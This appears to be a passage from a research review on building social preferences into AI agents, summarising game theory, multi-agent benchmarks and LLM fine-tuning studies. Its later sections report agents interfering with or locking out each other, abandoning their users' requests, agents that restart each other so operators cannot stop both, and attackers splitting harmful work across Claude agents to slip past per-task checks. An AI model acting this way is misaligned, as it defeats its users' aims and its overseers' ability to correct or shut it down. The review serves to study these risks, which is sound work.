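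Prosocial training did help in Clean Up, where only prosocial agents learned policies significantly better than random. But this success also depended on agents playing with the partners they had trained with. The best prosocial algorithm earned 189 per agent with its training group but only 14 when copies of a single agent filled every place, which suggests that its agents had divided the work among themselves.

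These scores count only the tested agents. Leibo and colleagues also measured the bots' rewards and found that bots usually earned more alongside prosocial agents than alongside selfish ones, except in games where the prosocial agents had not learned to do their part. An owner may therefore lose by using a prosocial agent even though everyone else gains.

The next version of the benchmark, *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), has more than 250 test scenarios. Prosocial agents again did worse overall. They did best in Clean Up, in versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, and in two of the three Commons Harvest games. Agapiou and colleagues had not tuned the algorithms carefully and warn against treating the scores as definitive.

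A high score on such a benchmark is also weak evidence that an agent can cooperate. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analysed a Melting Pot contest with 23 teams and 51 unseen scenarios. The top entries tended to earn their scores where cooperation was unnecessary, and the winner used hard-coded rules for particular games. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports that few entries in a later contest for LLM agents did well across different social settings, partly because of susceptibility to selfish behaviour.

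### The owner's choice as a game

An owner who expects its agent to meet other agents has to choose its agent's preferences with them in mind. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, propose analysing this as a preference selection game, in which each owner first picks its agent's reward function and the agents then bargain with one another. The idea goes back to Thomas Schelling, who pointed out in 1960 that a person can gain by delegating a negotiation to someone with different incentives, such as someone less eager to reach a deal. An owner can choose an AI agent's preferences much more freely than those of a human negotiator, who already has their own.

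The same analysis works for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the agents know each other's objectives and play an equilibrium. The owners' payoffs, in the original units, are then:

| Owner's agent | Owner's payoff against a selfish agent | Selfish agent's payoff | Owner's payoff against the same kind of agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selfish | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prosocial, λ = 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 or 0, about 2.5 on average |
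| Guilt term, β = 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 3 or 1 |

Two prosocial agents with λ = 1 don't both cooperate, because defecting against a cooperator scores 5 + 5 = 10, while cooperating scores only 3 + 6 = 9. The agents are playing Chicken, so one agent's owner gets 5 and the other's gets 0.

If the owners choose between selfish and prosocial agents, they face another Prisoner's Dilemma. A selfish agent earns more than a prosocial one would, getting 1 instead of 0 when the other agent is selfish and 5 instead of an average of 2.5 when the other is prosocial. Both owners therefore choose selfish agents and get 1 each. The guilt term changes this because an owner who chooses it loses nothing against a selfish agent and may get 3 instead of 1 against another agent with the same term.

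Bargaining can push owners towards agents that are tougher than they are themselves. Suppose two agents divide 10 units. Two flexible agents take 5 each, a tough agent gets 7 from a flexible one, and two tough agents fail to agree and get nothing. Each owner does best by choosing the opposite type to the other's, so the owners are playing Chicken. If they randomise in equilibrium, each chooses a tough agent 40 per cent of the time. Negotiations then fail in 16 per cent of cases, and each owner averages 4.2 instead of the 5 they would get if both chose flexible agents. Hadfield and Koh warn that such a "race to the bottom" could destroy the gains from agreement, but they don't estimate how likely it is.

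An envy term can provide this toughness, since it makes an agent reject low offers in the ultimatum game. The agent's owner gains from an other-regarding preference, but at the other side's expense.

An owner can also gain by making its agent more generous. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's Stag Hunt experiments, one prosocial agent often led a selfish partner to hunt stag, and both earned more. This works because the partner adapts and has no reason to exploit a stag hunter.

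Whether generous preferences survive competition depends heavily on whether others can observe them. If agents meet at random and can't observe each other's preferences, economic models weakly favour those that maximise only their own payoff, as Ao and Wu (2026) note in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*. But *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018) cites a finding that some otherwise stable outcomes may become unstable when preferences are only slightly observable. Mutual defection can become unstable in this way. If two agents with the guilt term recognise each other 5 per cent of the time, cooperate then, and otherwise defect, they average 1.1 with each other and never earn less than a selfish agent would.

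### Conditional cooperation and punishment

An agent that cooperates only with cooperators limits its losses. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, the trigger strategy earns 1 less than permanent defection does against a defector, and 1 more against another trigger player. Trigger players therefore earn more on average than defectors once they make up more than half the population, and competition then favours them.

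This requires agents to meet repeatedly, recognise each other and retaliate against the right target. Some Melting Pot bots in the Prisoner's Dilemma forgave one defection and, after the next, defected against everyone. A selfish agent visiting seven of them earned 33 to 52, while a prosocial visitor earned 8 to 10. When the bots retaliated after a single defection, the selfish visitor still earned 24 to 33. In Willis and colleagues' games, agents saw only how many others had cooperated, so they couldn't single out a free rider. Withdrawing one contribution in a group of 64 lowers every other member's payoff by only 0.03.

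Punishment can discourage defection if someone is willing to give up reward to punish. In the experiments of McKee and colleagues, selfish agents learned to stop fining each other and never learned to cooperate. An envy term can give an agent a reason to punish, as it did when a single envious agent protected the apples in the Harvest experiment of Hughes and colleagues. But that agent's owner bears the loss from fining while everyone benefits, so each owner would prefer that somebody else's agent do the punishing. Agents must also be able to impose losses on one another, which other owners may not accept.

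### Proof and the choice of partners

An owner can try to make cooperation credible by limiting what its agent can do. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments with people that suggest handing decisions to a fixed agent works as a commitment, because participants can't change course during the game.

Ao and Wu modelled what such commitments do over time. In their model, some people are selfish and the others are conditional cooperators, who get an extra benefit from mutual cooperation. Each person chooses either a "moral" AI that can't defect or an unconstrained one, and others can see the choice. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and an extra benefit of 3, conditional cooperators without AI can sustain cooperation only if they make up at least half of the population. Moral AI lowers this threshold to one sixth.

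However, selfish people gain the most from it. If 30 per cent of the population are conditional cooperators, the model implies that about half of them choose moral AI. Leaving out the extra benefit, the average payoffs are:

| Person and AI | Average payoff |
| --- | --- |
| Conditional cooperator, moral AI | 0.90 |
| Conditional cooperator, unconstrained AI | 1.32 |
| Selfish person, unconstrained AI | 1.64 |

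Everyone would have received a payoff of 1 without AI. If people with higher payoffs become more common, the share of conditional cooperators falls to one sixth, at which point nobody chooses moral AI. When others can see the choice only half the time, the decline stops at one third, because an unseen commitment is less attractive. This is a theoretical result about a commitment to cooperate with everyone, including defectors.

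Certificates of agents' preferences could let caring agents cooperate only with each other. Suppose every agent with the guilt term (β = 0.6) has a certificate, some selfish agents have fakes, and agents with the guilt term cooperate only with certificate holders. If half of all agents have the guilt term, they earn more on average than selfish agents as long as fewer than 40 per cent of selfish agents have fakes. If only a tenth have the guilt term, the limit is 11 per cent, because above that most certificate holders are selfish and cooperating with certificate holders isn't worthwhile.

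Even below these limits, agents still benefit from faking. With half of the population caring and 20 per cent of selfish agents holding fakes, a genuine holder averages 1.9 and a faker averages 3. Economists have long recognised that human signals of trustworthiness attract imitators once they work. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) therefore models preferences, the ability to detect them and the ability to fake them as evolving together.

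In principle, agents could avoid certificates by reading each other's source code. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself gets a payoff of 3 against a copy, and no other program can exploit it. Hadfield and Koh cite work by Moshe Tennenholtz showing that such programs can make mutual cooperation an equilibrium even in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. But each agent must be sure that the code it reads is the code the other agent runs. With neural networks, reading the code reveals little about what an agent will do, and Hadfield and Koh stress that even developers can't be sure what their agents are optimising.

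Current standards offer much less. The Agent2Agent protocol requires an agent to publish its provider, version and capabilities, but Ao and Wu point out that this doesn't certify any limit on its behaviour. Readable code doesn't guarantee that cooperative agents will win, either. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), LLM agents played by submitting programs that others could read. When the experimenters simulated competition between cooperative, deceptive and payoff-maximising agents in the Coin Game, the payoff maximisers took over.

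Proof of which AI a person uses can be more valuable when people choose their partners. Ao and Wu show that if people can refuse to interact, there is an equilibrium where everyone uses moral AI and turns away anyone who doesn't. Selfish people adopt it too, because they would otherwise have no partners, and everyone gets a payoff of 3. This equilibrium requires that people can see which AI others use and that refusing gives a higher payoff than being exploited. The same rules also allow equilibria in which selfish people keep their unconstrained AI and get higher payoffs than the conditional cooperators.

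## Effects on how predictable a group is

Several of the preference terms described so far turn a game with one bad equilibrium into one with several equilibria, some of them good. Whether this makes a group harder to predict depends on the measure of predictability, and a designer can check at least four measures.

The simplest measure of a group's predictability is the number of equilibria and what each party gets in them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, selfish agents have one equilibrium. A prosocial weight λ between 1/3 and 2 turns the game into Chicken, and a guilt term β above 0.4 turns it into the Stag Hunt. Each of these games has three equilibria, including one in which both agents randomise.

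Training the same agents repeatedly with different random seeds shows how often they reach each outcome. In Wei and colleagues' harder version of Cleanup, for example, even the most successful reward failed in one run out of ten to get both agents cleaning. Most of these studies used too few runs to find rare failures reliably. If a group fails in one run out of ten, five runs have a 59 per cent chance of showing no failure.

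A designer can also change a weight slightly and see whether the group's behavior changes. In Willis and colleagues' Commons Harvest experiment, the group's total reward nearly doubled when λ rose from 1/2 to 2/3. Near such a threshold, a small error in the weight can greatly change the group's total reward.

Tests of single agents do not always predict what a group of them will do. An agent with λ above 2 cooperates with both cooperators and defectors, so testing it against each is enough to predict that two such agents will cooperate. An agent with β = 0.6 cooperates with a partner that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects, so the same tests do not show which equilibrium two such agents will reach.

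### Altruism in congestion games

In a congestion game, players choose among roads or servers that slow down as more players use them. Researchers measure how much uncoordinated choices increase delay by dividing the total delay in an equilibrium by the lowest possible total. The ratio for the worst equilibrium is called the price of anarchy, and the ratio for the best equilibrium is called the price of stability.

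Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2010), in *The Impact of Altruism on the Efficiency of Atomic Congestion Games*, found that the worst equilibrium can get worse as players become more altruistic. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, restated this result and added others. With their altruism measure converted to λ, the ratios for delays that grow linearly with the number of users are:

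| λ | Worst equilibrium, any network | Best equilibrium, upper limit | Worst pure equilibrium, each player picks one server from a common list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 1.33 | 1.14 |
| Very large | 3 | 1 | 1 |

In general networks, caring about others improves the guarantee for the best equilibrium but worsens the guarantee for the worst one, so the range of possible results widens. These guarantees are limits over all networks of a given kind, and a particular network may do much better.

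An example from Chen and colleagues shows how caring about others can keep players stuck in a worse outcome. Three players each have a main road and a side road. At λ = 1, each user of a main road adds 1.5 to the delay of everyone on it, and each user of a side road adds 1. Each player can take its own two roads, or a detour over both other players' main roads and one of their side roads. If all three use their own roads, each has a delay of 2.5, and the total is 7.5. If all three take detours, each main road carries two players, so each player has a delay of 7, and the total is 21.

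If one player then goes back to its own roads, which the others are still using for their detours, its delay falls from 7 to 6.5, but the total delay rises from 21 to 21.5. A selfish player still goes back. The others then gain by doing the same, and the total falls to 7.5. A player with λ = 1 weighs its own gain of 0.5 against an equal rise in the total, so it has no reason to move. On these roads, the good outcome is the only pure equilibrium when λ is below 1, but the detours are also an equilibrium when λ is 1 or more.

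Shared costs can create the same trap. Suppose four agents split the cost of whichever service they use, and one service costs 1 while the other costs 8. If all four use the expensive one, each pays 2. An agent that leaves pays 1 instead, but the group then pays 9, because the other three still pay 8. At λ = 1, no agent has a reason to leave. Selfish agents would stay only if the expensive service cost 4 or less. For n agents, Chen and colleagues' result implies that the worst equilibrium can cost n(1 + λ) times the minimum.

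*Altruism, selfishness, and spite in traffic routing* (2008) gives an earlier result in the opposite direction, for drivers who count both their own delay and the delay they cause others. It proves that if every driver's weight on the delay caused to others is at least some positive number, the price of anarchy is at most 1 divided by that number. A weight of 0.5 therefore limits total delay to twice the minimum. The two results are compatible because the earlier model treats traffic as a continuous flow, in which one driver's move changes almost nothing. In the three-player example, a single move puts a third player on a main road, and that disruption keeps the altruists from moving. Small groups of AI agents that each use a large share of a resource are closer to the three-player example.

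Differences between players weaken the guarantees further. For a network that mixes selfish players with completely altruistic ones, Chen and colleagues proved only that the ratio is at most 7, though the true maximum may be lower. In *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games*, Hoefer and Skopalik show that games with altruists often have no pure equilibrium, and that deciding whether a given game has one is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast for every large case. Without a pure equilibrium, players who take turns improving their positions never settle. The exception is a network where every delay grows linearly from some starting value. There, players who take turns this way do settle, even if they care about others to different degrees.

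### Weaker threats in repeated games

Cooperation between selfish agents often depends on a threat to stop cooperating. Bernheim and Stark (1988) argued in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* that altruists have trouble enforcing agreements because they may be very reluctant to punish betrayal.

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't show this effect. Suppose two agents play the trigger strategy described earlier, so that one defection ends cooperation for good. With a prosocial weight, a defector gets 5 + 5λ once and 1 + 2λ in each later round, while continued cooperation is worth 3 + 6λ per round. The threat works if the probability of another round is at least

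(2 − λ)/(4 + 3λ).

This falls from 50 per cent at λ = 0 to 33 per cent at λ = 1/3. Caring about the group reduces the temptation to defect. It also makes the punishment harsher, because each agent counts the group's loss as well as its own.

Above λ = 1/3, permanent mutual defection is no longer a credible threat, since each agent would rather cooperate with a defector than join it. The pair can instead threaten to switch to the lopsided Chicken equilibrium in which the offender cooperates and the other agent exploits it. The required probability is then (2 − λ)/5, which is only 20 per cent at λ = 1. But the agents must agree on who the offender was, because switching to the other lopsided equilibrium by mistake would reward the offender.

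Nakao (2008), in *Can Altruism Hinder Cooperation?*, gives a game where caring does weaken the threat. In each round, two agents choose how much to give each other. A gift of size g is worth g to the receiver and costs the giver either g² or g⁴, depending on the version. If one agent gives less than they agreed, both go back to giving only what they would give without any threat. For selfish agents, that is nothing. Nakao's formula gives the following minimum probabilities of another round for sustaining the gifts that are best for the pair:

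| λ | Cost g² | Cost g⁴ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.05 | 49% | 34% |
| 1/3 | 44% | 37% |
| 1 | 40% | 36% |
| 5 | 35% | 34% |

When the cost is g⁴, small gifts cost very little, so agents with a λ of only 0.05 keep giving 0.23 per round after the agreement breaks down, compared with 0.63 under the agreement. They still get nearly half of the benefit of full cooperation, so the threat of a breakdown is weak. When the cost is g², the same agents give only 0.02 after a breakdown, and the threat remains almost as strong as before.

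If the probability of another round is 30 per cent and the cost is g⁴, selfish agents can sustain the best gifts while agents with a λ of 0.05 can't. But caring agents do much better than selfish agents once an agreement has failed, and at λ = 5 they give 0.59 without any threat. Nakao mentions studies of group lending in which borrowers with close social ties were more likely to default, as the theory would predict if those ties make people less willing to penalise one another.

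Hwang and Bowles (2008), in *Is altruism bad for cooperation?*, found a similar effect where group members punish one another directly. Each member chooses an effort between 0 and 1 that benefits everyone. Members want to harm those who contribute less than half, but altruism works against that wish. If ρ is the strength of this reciprocity and a is the weight each member puts on the others' average payoff, a member escapes punishment by making an effort of at least

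(ρ − a)/(2ρ).

With ρ = 0.14, this is 0.5 when a = 0 but 0.25 when a = 0.07. Suppose four members each receive 0.3 for every unit of effort anyone makes, and that altruism doesn't change what it costs to punish. With no altruism, the threat of punishment keeps everyone's effort at 0.5. As altruism (a) rises to 0.056, effort falls to 0.3 and each member's payoff drops from 0.475 to 0.315. Beyond that point the threat no longer matters and effort rises with altruism, but it doesn't return to 0.5 until a reaches about 0.67. Hwang and Bowles cite an experiment with people in which unconditional altruists were significantly less likely to punish low contributors.

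This means that a designer who tests only a weight of zero and a high weight may learn little about the weights in between. It also means that a preference term and a system of penalties may work worse together than either does alone.

### Agents with different ideas of fairness

A group may fail to cooperate even if every agent wants a fair outcome. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied cases in which independently trained agents follow different but reasonable principles for choosing among mutually beneficial outcomes. They call this normative disagreement. Their smallest example is a game where two players choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert:

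| | Bach | Stravinsky |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The agents get a higher total payoff if they both go to the Bach concert (5, compared with 4 for Stravinsky), but equal payoffs if they both go to Stravinsky. Choosing the concert with a fair coin toss that both can see would maximise the product of their expected payoffs. If one agent insists on the highest total and the other on equality, they go to different concerts and both get nothing.

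The preference terms described earlier can produce this disagreement. Two agents with λ above 1 both prefer Bach, even the one that gets only 1, because the extra unit in the total outweighs its own loss. Two agents with a guilt term above 2/3 both prefer Stravinsky. If the first agent has the prosocial weight and the second has the guilt term, the first prefers Bach and the second prefers Stravinsky, as selfish agents would. If they swap objectives, they still disagree, but each prefers the concert that pays the other more.

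Stastny and colleagues tested how well agents perform with partners from the same training run and from separate runs. One kind of agent learned a cooperative policy based on a chosen measure of welfare, and a second policy for punishing partners that defected from the first. Welfare was either the total reward or the total minus a penalty for inequality. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, where cooperation has one obvious meaning, agents from separate runs usually cooperated.

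They then used a version of the Coin Game that allows disagreement. Two agents can collect one kind of coin only by moving onto it together, which gives the highest total but benefits one agent more. Only the agent of the matching colour can collect the other kind. On one view of fairness, the agent that gains less from the joint coins should sometimes take a coin of its own. An agent that maximises the total may treat this as defection and punish it.

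Separately trained agents scored 0.82 when both maximised the total and 0.95 when both penalised inequality, on a scale where 0 is a breakdown and 1 is the best result by at least one of those two measures. When one agent maximised the total and the other penalised inequality, they scored 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which agent had which objective. In the arrangement that scored 0.92, the agent with the advantage would presumably share it, and the other didn't try to get more.

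Such failures can also occur without explicit principles. Stastny and colleagues also trained agents with a method that accounts for how the partner will learn, without giving them any measure of welfare. In the repeated concert game, each pair looked cooperative during its own training, but different training runs settled on different concerts, and agents from separate runs then failed to coordinate.

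As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues built agents that accept a set of principles. If the partner seems to be following another principle in the set, the agent tries a different one instead of punishing. When at least one agent accepted both principles, scores in the Coin Game ranged from 0.69 to 0.95. But a flexible agent adopts whichever principle an inflexible partner follows, so owners have a reason to build inflexible agents.

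The trade-off has a mathematical basis. Suppose each agent's policy belongs to an equilibrium that maximises the measure the agent prefers. When the two agents play each other, neither can get more than the lower of its payoffs in the two equilibria, because otherwise it would have gained by switching policies in one of them. In the concert game, this limits their payoffs to 2 and 1 per round. A policy that does better against partners with a range of principles can't be part of an equilibrium, so some partner can exploit it.

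### Groups of similar agents

Using the same agent throughout a group avoids disagreements between agents of different designs, but it makes mistakes more likely to coincide. Suppose each of ten agents defects in one round out of ten. If they decide independently, all ten defect together about once in ten billion rounds. If they always decide alike, all ten defect together once in ten rounds, even though the average rate of defection is the same.

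Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports this kind of conformity in experiments with Claude models. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where agents could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. In another experiment, agents shared a system that could process only a limited number of jobs. With no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests, and in one run the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. Anthropic expects less conformity in real use, where agents will have different histories and come from different developers, but it still expects more than among people.

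The agents in these experiments had no added social preference. Giving them all the same preference term wouldn't necessarily make their behaviour less alike, and every agent would share any error in the term.

Anthropic also tested what agents do when their instructions conflict. In each episode, three copies of one model had to convert the same Python program, each into a different language and without knowing about the others. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours for each model. With every model, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began interfering with one another's work.

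Among groups of Mythos 5 agents, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended with one agent shutting out the others or never reached a settlement. The final state of a Mythos 5 group is therefore highly predictable. The behaviour leading up to it is less reassuring, because agents built on the most capable models often locked the others out before they reversed course and negotiated.

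Anthropic concludes that prosocial behaviour doesn't simply increase with other capabilities. A more capable model doesn't necessarily coordinate better, and it can take forceful action sooner. The terms of a truce may be hard to foresee. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to choose a language by performance contest. The agent working in Rust reasoned that Rust would probably win and looked for measures that seemed neutral. The losing agents accepted the result and gave up on what their users had asked for. Every group contained three copies of one model, so the 98 per cent figure doesn't predict how Mythos 5 would behave with other models.

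### Safe members and unsafe groups

Developers usually test a model by itself. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compares single agents with organisations of several agents on the same consultancy and software tasks, such as increasing the profit from loans. On average, the organisations did better on business goals and worse on ethics, even though their agents were ethically aligned. Human raters also judged the organisations' proposals less ethical.

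Single agents refused more often, which partly explains the difference. In an organisation, one agent responds to the prompt with an initial proposal, and others with different specialities improve it. The work that single agents did produce was also substantially less harmful.

Other safety properties can be lost in the same way. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026) cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents can be corrigible individually but not collectively. A corrigible agent lets its operators correct it or shut it down. For example, suppose two agents each stop when told to, but restart any program their work depends on. If they depend on each other, an operator who stops them one at a time never stops both. A preference term that rewards an agent for its partner's success could give the agent another reason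 to restart its partner.

Anderson's clearest real example is a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers used Claude to split harmful work into tasks that looked harmless, then gave these to other Claude agents. Checks on individual tasks did not detect the campaign's purpose.

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue more generally against relying on tests of isolated systems. Such tests use a fixed set of situations, but people, institutions and other AI systems respond to a system once it is in use. Its performance then depends on which equilibrium they all reach. Deploying it can shift them from one equilibrium to another, and the change may be difficult or impossible to reverse. In one of their hypothetical examples, restaurant-booking agents make phantom reservations to secure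 tables for their users, restaurants respond by overbooking, and diners find "fully booked" restaurants with empty tables, even though each system does what its designers asked.

Trivedi and colleagues argue that developers would struggle to predict how others will adapt, because no past data covers a system that has never existed, people may change their behaviour in response to the prediction itself, and the possible combinations of responses quickly become too many to model. They add that even a single system would have to operate among people and institutions that adapt to it, in reply to the objection that one well-aligned system would be easier to keep safe than many interacting ones.

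Trivedi and colleagues present an argument, not an experiment. It supports the claim in their title less firmly than it supports a weaker one, that fixed tests can't establish how a group will behave but tests with partners that adapt can still reveal likely failures. They recommend such tests, although they find that no existing method meets all their requirements. For other-regarding preferences, a suitable test would check whether partners that keep learning start to exploit the agent.

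### When a shared weight makes a group steadier

A strong weight that all agents share can also remove uncertainty. In the original Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation is the only equilibrium when both agents have λ above 2. In the concert game, both equilibria remain at any λ, but agents with λ above 1 at least agree on which is better.

Even a small weight λ is sometimes enough to eliminate an equilibrium. Suppose two agents each send a job to either server A, where the delay equals the number of jobs, or server B, where it is always 2. If both choose A, each job waits 2 and the total is 4. A selfish agent gains nothing by moving its job to B, so this is an equilibrium. With any λ above zero, the agent moves because that reduces the total to 3. The two remaining pure equilibria differ only in which job goes to which server.

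This helps only if agents settle on definite choices. Chen and colleagues show that if ten agents each pick one of ten identical servers at random, they are in equilibrium whatever their weights. If the delay at each server equals the number of agents using it, their expected total delay is 19, compared with 10 if each used a different server.

Training results can also become less sensitive to the weight. In Commons Harvest, the average total hardly changed as λ rose from 2/3 to 3/2, so a designer who chose λ = 1 would have had room for error in both directions.

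All of this assumes that every agent has the weight. If an agent with λ above 2 meets a selfish one in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the outcome is just as easy to predict, but the selfish agent exploits the other's cooperation.

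## Putting social preferences into language models

The reinforcement learners in Cleanup and Harvest had no habits before training, so their reward shaped all their later behavior. A large language model already has habits before a designer adds any social preference, because it was pre-trained to predict human-written text and then post-trained to be helpful and refuse harmful requests. When it works as an agent, its weights usually stay fixed and it receives no reward. The payoffs of a game are only numbers in its prompt. A designer who wants it to act on "own payoff + λW" must either describe that objective in the prompt or train the model further.

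Language models can have strong social habits before a designer adds any preference. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. GPT-4o cooperated 97 per cent of the time as first player and 98 per cent of the time as second player after the first had cooperated, compared with 30 and 31 per cent for people. Its choices hardly changed when the payoffs did. From its choices in this and two other games, Lu and colleagues estimated a guilt term of 0.61, against 0.24 for people, so any preference a designer adds to GPT-4o has to operate alongside this existing one.

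### Describing the preference in the prompt

One way to try to give a language model social preferences without training is to describe them in the prompt. Lu and colleagues told GPT-4o either that it was purely self-interested or that it balanced self-interest against the moral rule of acting as it would want everyone to act. Under both descriptions, it cooperated at high rates and did not respond to payoffs as the description implied.

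More concrete instructions have had clearer effects. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) used the Centipede Game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take most of a pot or pass. A player who takes gets three quarters of the pot, the other gets the rest, and the game ends. Each pass adds 40 to the pot. If the players pass all six times, they get nothing in one version of the game and equal shares in the other.

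| Turn | Taker gets | Other gets | λ needed to pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 60 | 20 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 90 | 30 | 5/4 |
| 4 | 120 | 40 | 7/4 |
| 5 | 150 | 50 | 9/4 |

The last column assumes that the other player will take at the next turn. Passing at turn 1 then lowers a player's own payoff by 10 (30 − 20) and raises the pair's total by 40, so it is worthwhile once λ reaches 1/4. The player's loss from passing grows each turn while the pair's gain stays at 40, so a moderately prosocial player should pass early and take later.

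Saponara and colleagues gave eight models the SVO profiles of experiment participants. Each prompt listed a participant's six choices about how to divide points, the resulting SVO angle and a label for it. Models given profiles with higher angles took less often at every turn except the last turn of the zero-payoff version, where taking saves both players from getting nothing. Models also generally became more likely to take as the game went on.

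The profiles brought the models' play closer to people's, reducing the average error by 25 per cent in the zero-payoff version and 36 per cent in the equal-shares version. But in the zero-payoff version, an agent that chose at random still came closer to human play than six of the eight models did.

### Training on calculated choices

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers. Lu and colleagues calculated the answers from two objectives and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each. The selfish objective was the agent's own expected payoff. The moral objective was

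(1 − κ) × own payoff against the expected partner + κ × own payoff if the partner used the same strategy,

with κ = 0.5. Both parts count only the agent's own payoff, so this is not strictly an other-regarding preference. It discourages exploitation because the agent could be in either role, and must count what it would lose if a partner treated it the same way.

In one training example, each player gets 81 if both cooperate and 38 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the other player gets 34. Lu and colleagues assumed that partners cooperate 28 per cent of the time after cooperation and 11 per cent after defection, the average rates that people in an earlier experiment expected of others. For the first player, cooperating is worth 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2 and defecting is worth 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7, so even a selfish first player should cooperate. A selfish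 second player should defect after its partner cooperates, because 90 is more than 81.

The moral objective reverses that second choice. Defecting after cooperation gains the agent about 1.5 points against the expected partner, averaged over both roles. But the agent would lose 19 points if the partner used the same strategy, so the agent should cooperate in return.

Each training set had 400 examples of this one game with different payoffs and written-out reasoning. Afterwards, the selfish agent never returned cooperation, while the moral agent did so 89 per cent of the time. Lu and colleagues then estimated the agents' preferences from their choices:

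| Agent | Envy (α) | Guilt (β) | Moral weight (κ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o before fine-tuning | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Selfish agent, target | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Selfish agent, estimate | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Moral agent, target | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Moral agent, estimate | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

The moral weight was close to its target, but the moral agent kept much of GPT-4o's original guilt term, and even the selfish agent kept some of it.

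The training also transferred unevenly. In an ultimatum game, the selfish agent always rejected an offer of 15 and was left with only 10, whereas an agent that maximised its own payoff would have accepted. But the two agents behaved differently from each other in moral dilemmas about self-driving cars and in a pricing game, neither of which was in the training data.

### Rewarding moral choices

Reinforcement learning comes closest to the reward shaping described in earlier sections. The model plays a game, receives a reward for each action, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned higher rewards. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model, this way on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

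The rewards are based on two ethical theories. The utilitarian reward is the two players' total payoff. The deontological (duty-based) reward penalizes an agent for defecting against a partner whose last move was to cooperate. A third reward combines this penalty with the agent's own payoff.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the utilitarian reward makes cooperation better whatever the partner does, as in Garrido-Merchán's example. With a penalty of 3 and a partner that repeats its last move, the combined reward instead gives the agent a reason to treat its partner as the partner treated it. After the partner cooperates, defecting is worth 5 − 3 = 2 and cooperating is worth 3. After the partner defects, there is no penalty, so defecting is worth 1 and cooperating is worth 0.

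Tennant and colleagues trained Gemma with moral rewards, and it learned strategies that fitted them. When they first trained it only on its own payoff and then switched to a moral reward, it unlearned the selfish strategy. Some of the moral strategies also carried over to four other matrix games.

The model trained on the utilitarian reward cooperated unconditionally, which leaves it open to exploitation. Its cooperation also doesn't show what it learned, because a model that maximizes the sum of both payoffs and a model that simply picks the cooperative action make the same choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Distinguishing them requires games where cooperating lowers the total payoff.

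*MoralReason* (2025) applied reinforcement learning to written moral dilemmas. On unfamiliar dilemmas, training a model towards utilitarian choices raised its agreement with utilitarianism from 0.21 to 0.96. Deontological training raised agreement with deontology from 0.21 to 0.66, and training towards virtue ethics worked less well. Written dilemmas can test whether a principle extends to new cases, but they contain no partner who could learn to exploit the agent.

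### Reciprocity without a social preference

A designer can also leave the agent self-interested and change how it learns. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) first trained several open models with ordinary reinforcement learning, each agent on its own reward. All of them learned to play greedily, even those that started out fairly cooperative.

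They then used Advantage Alignment, a method that takes account of how the partner's behaviour depends on its own rewards. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out for an agent than its average result. Ordinary training reinforces an action in proportion to the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment reinforces it in proportion to

own advantage + w × partner's advantage × own recent advantages,

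where w is a weight and "own recent advantages" is a sum in which later rounds count for more.

Suppose w is 1 and a generous action has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and 1 for its partner. If the agent's recent advantages add up to 2, the result is −0.5 + 2 = 1.5, and training reinforces generosity. If they add up to −2, the result is −2.5, and training discourages it. The agent learns to be generous only when things have gone well for it. Its own recent advantages determine whether the partner's reward counts for or against an action, whereas under λW the partner's reward would have a fixed positive weight.

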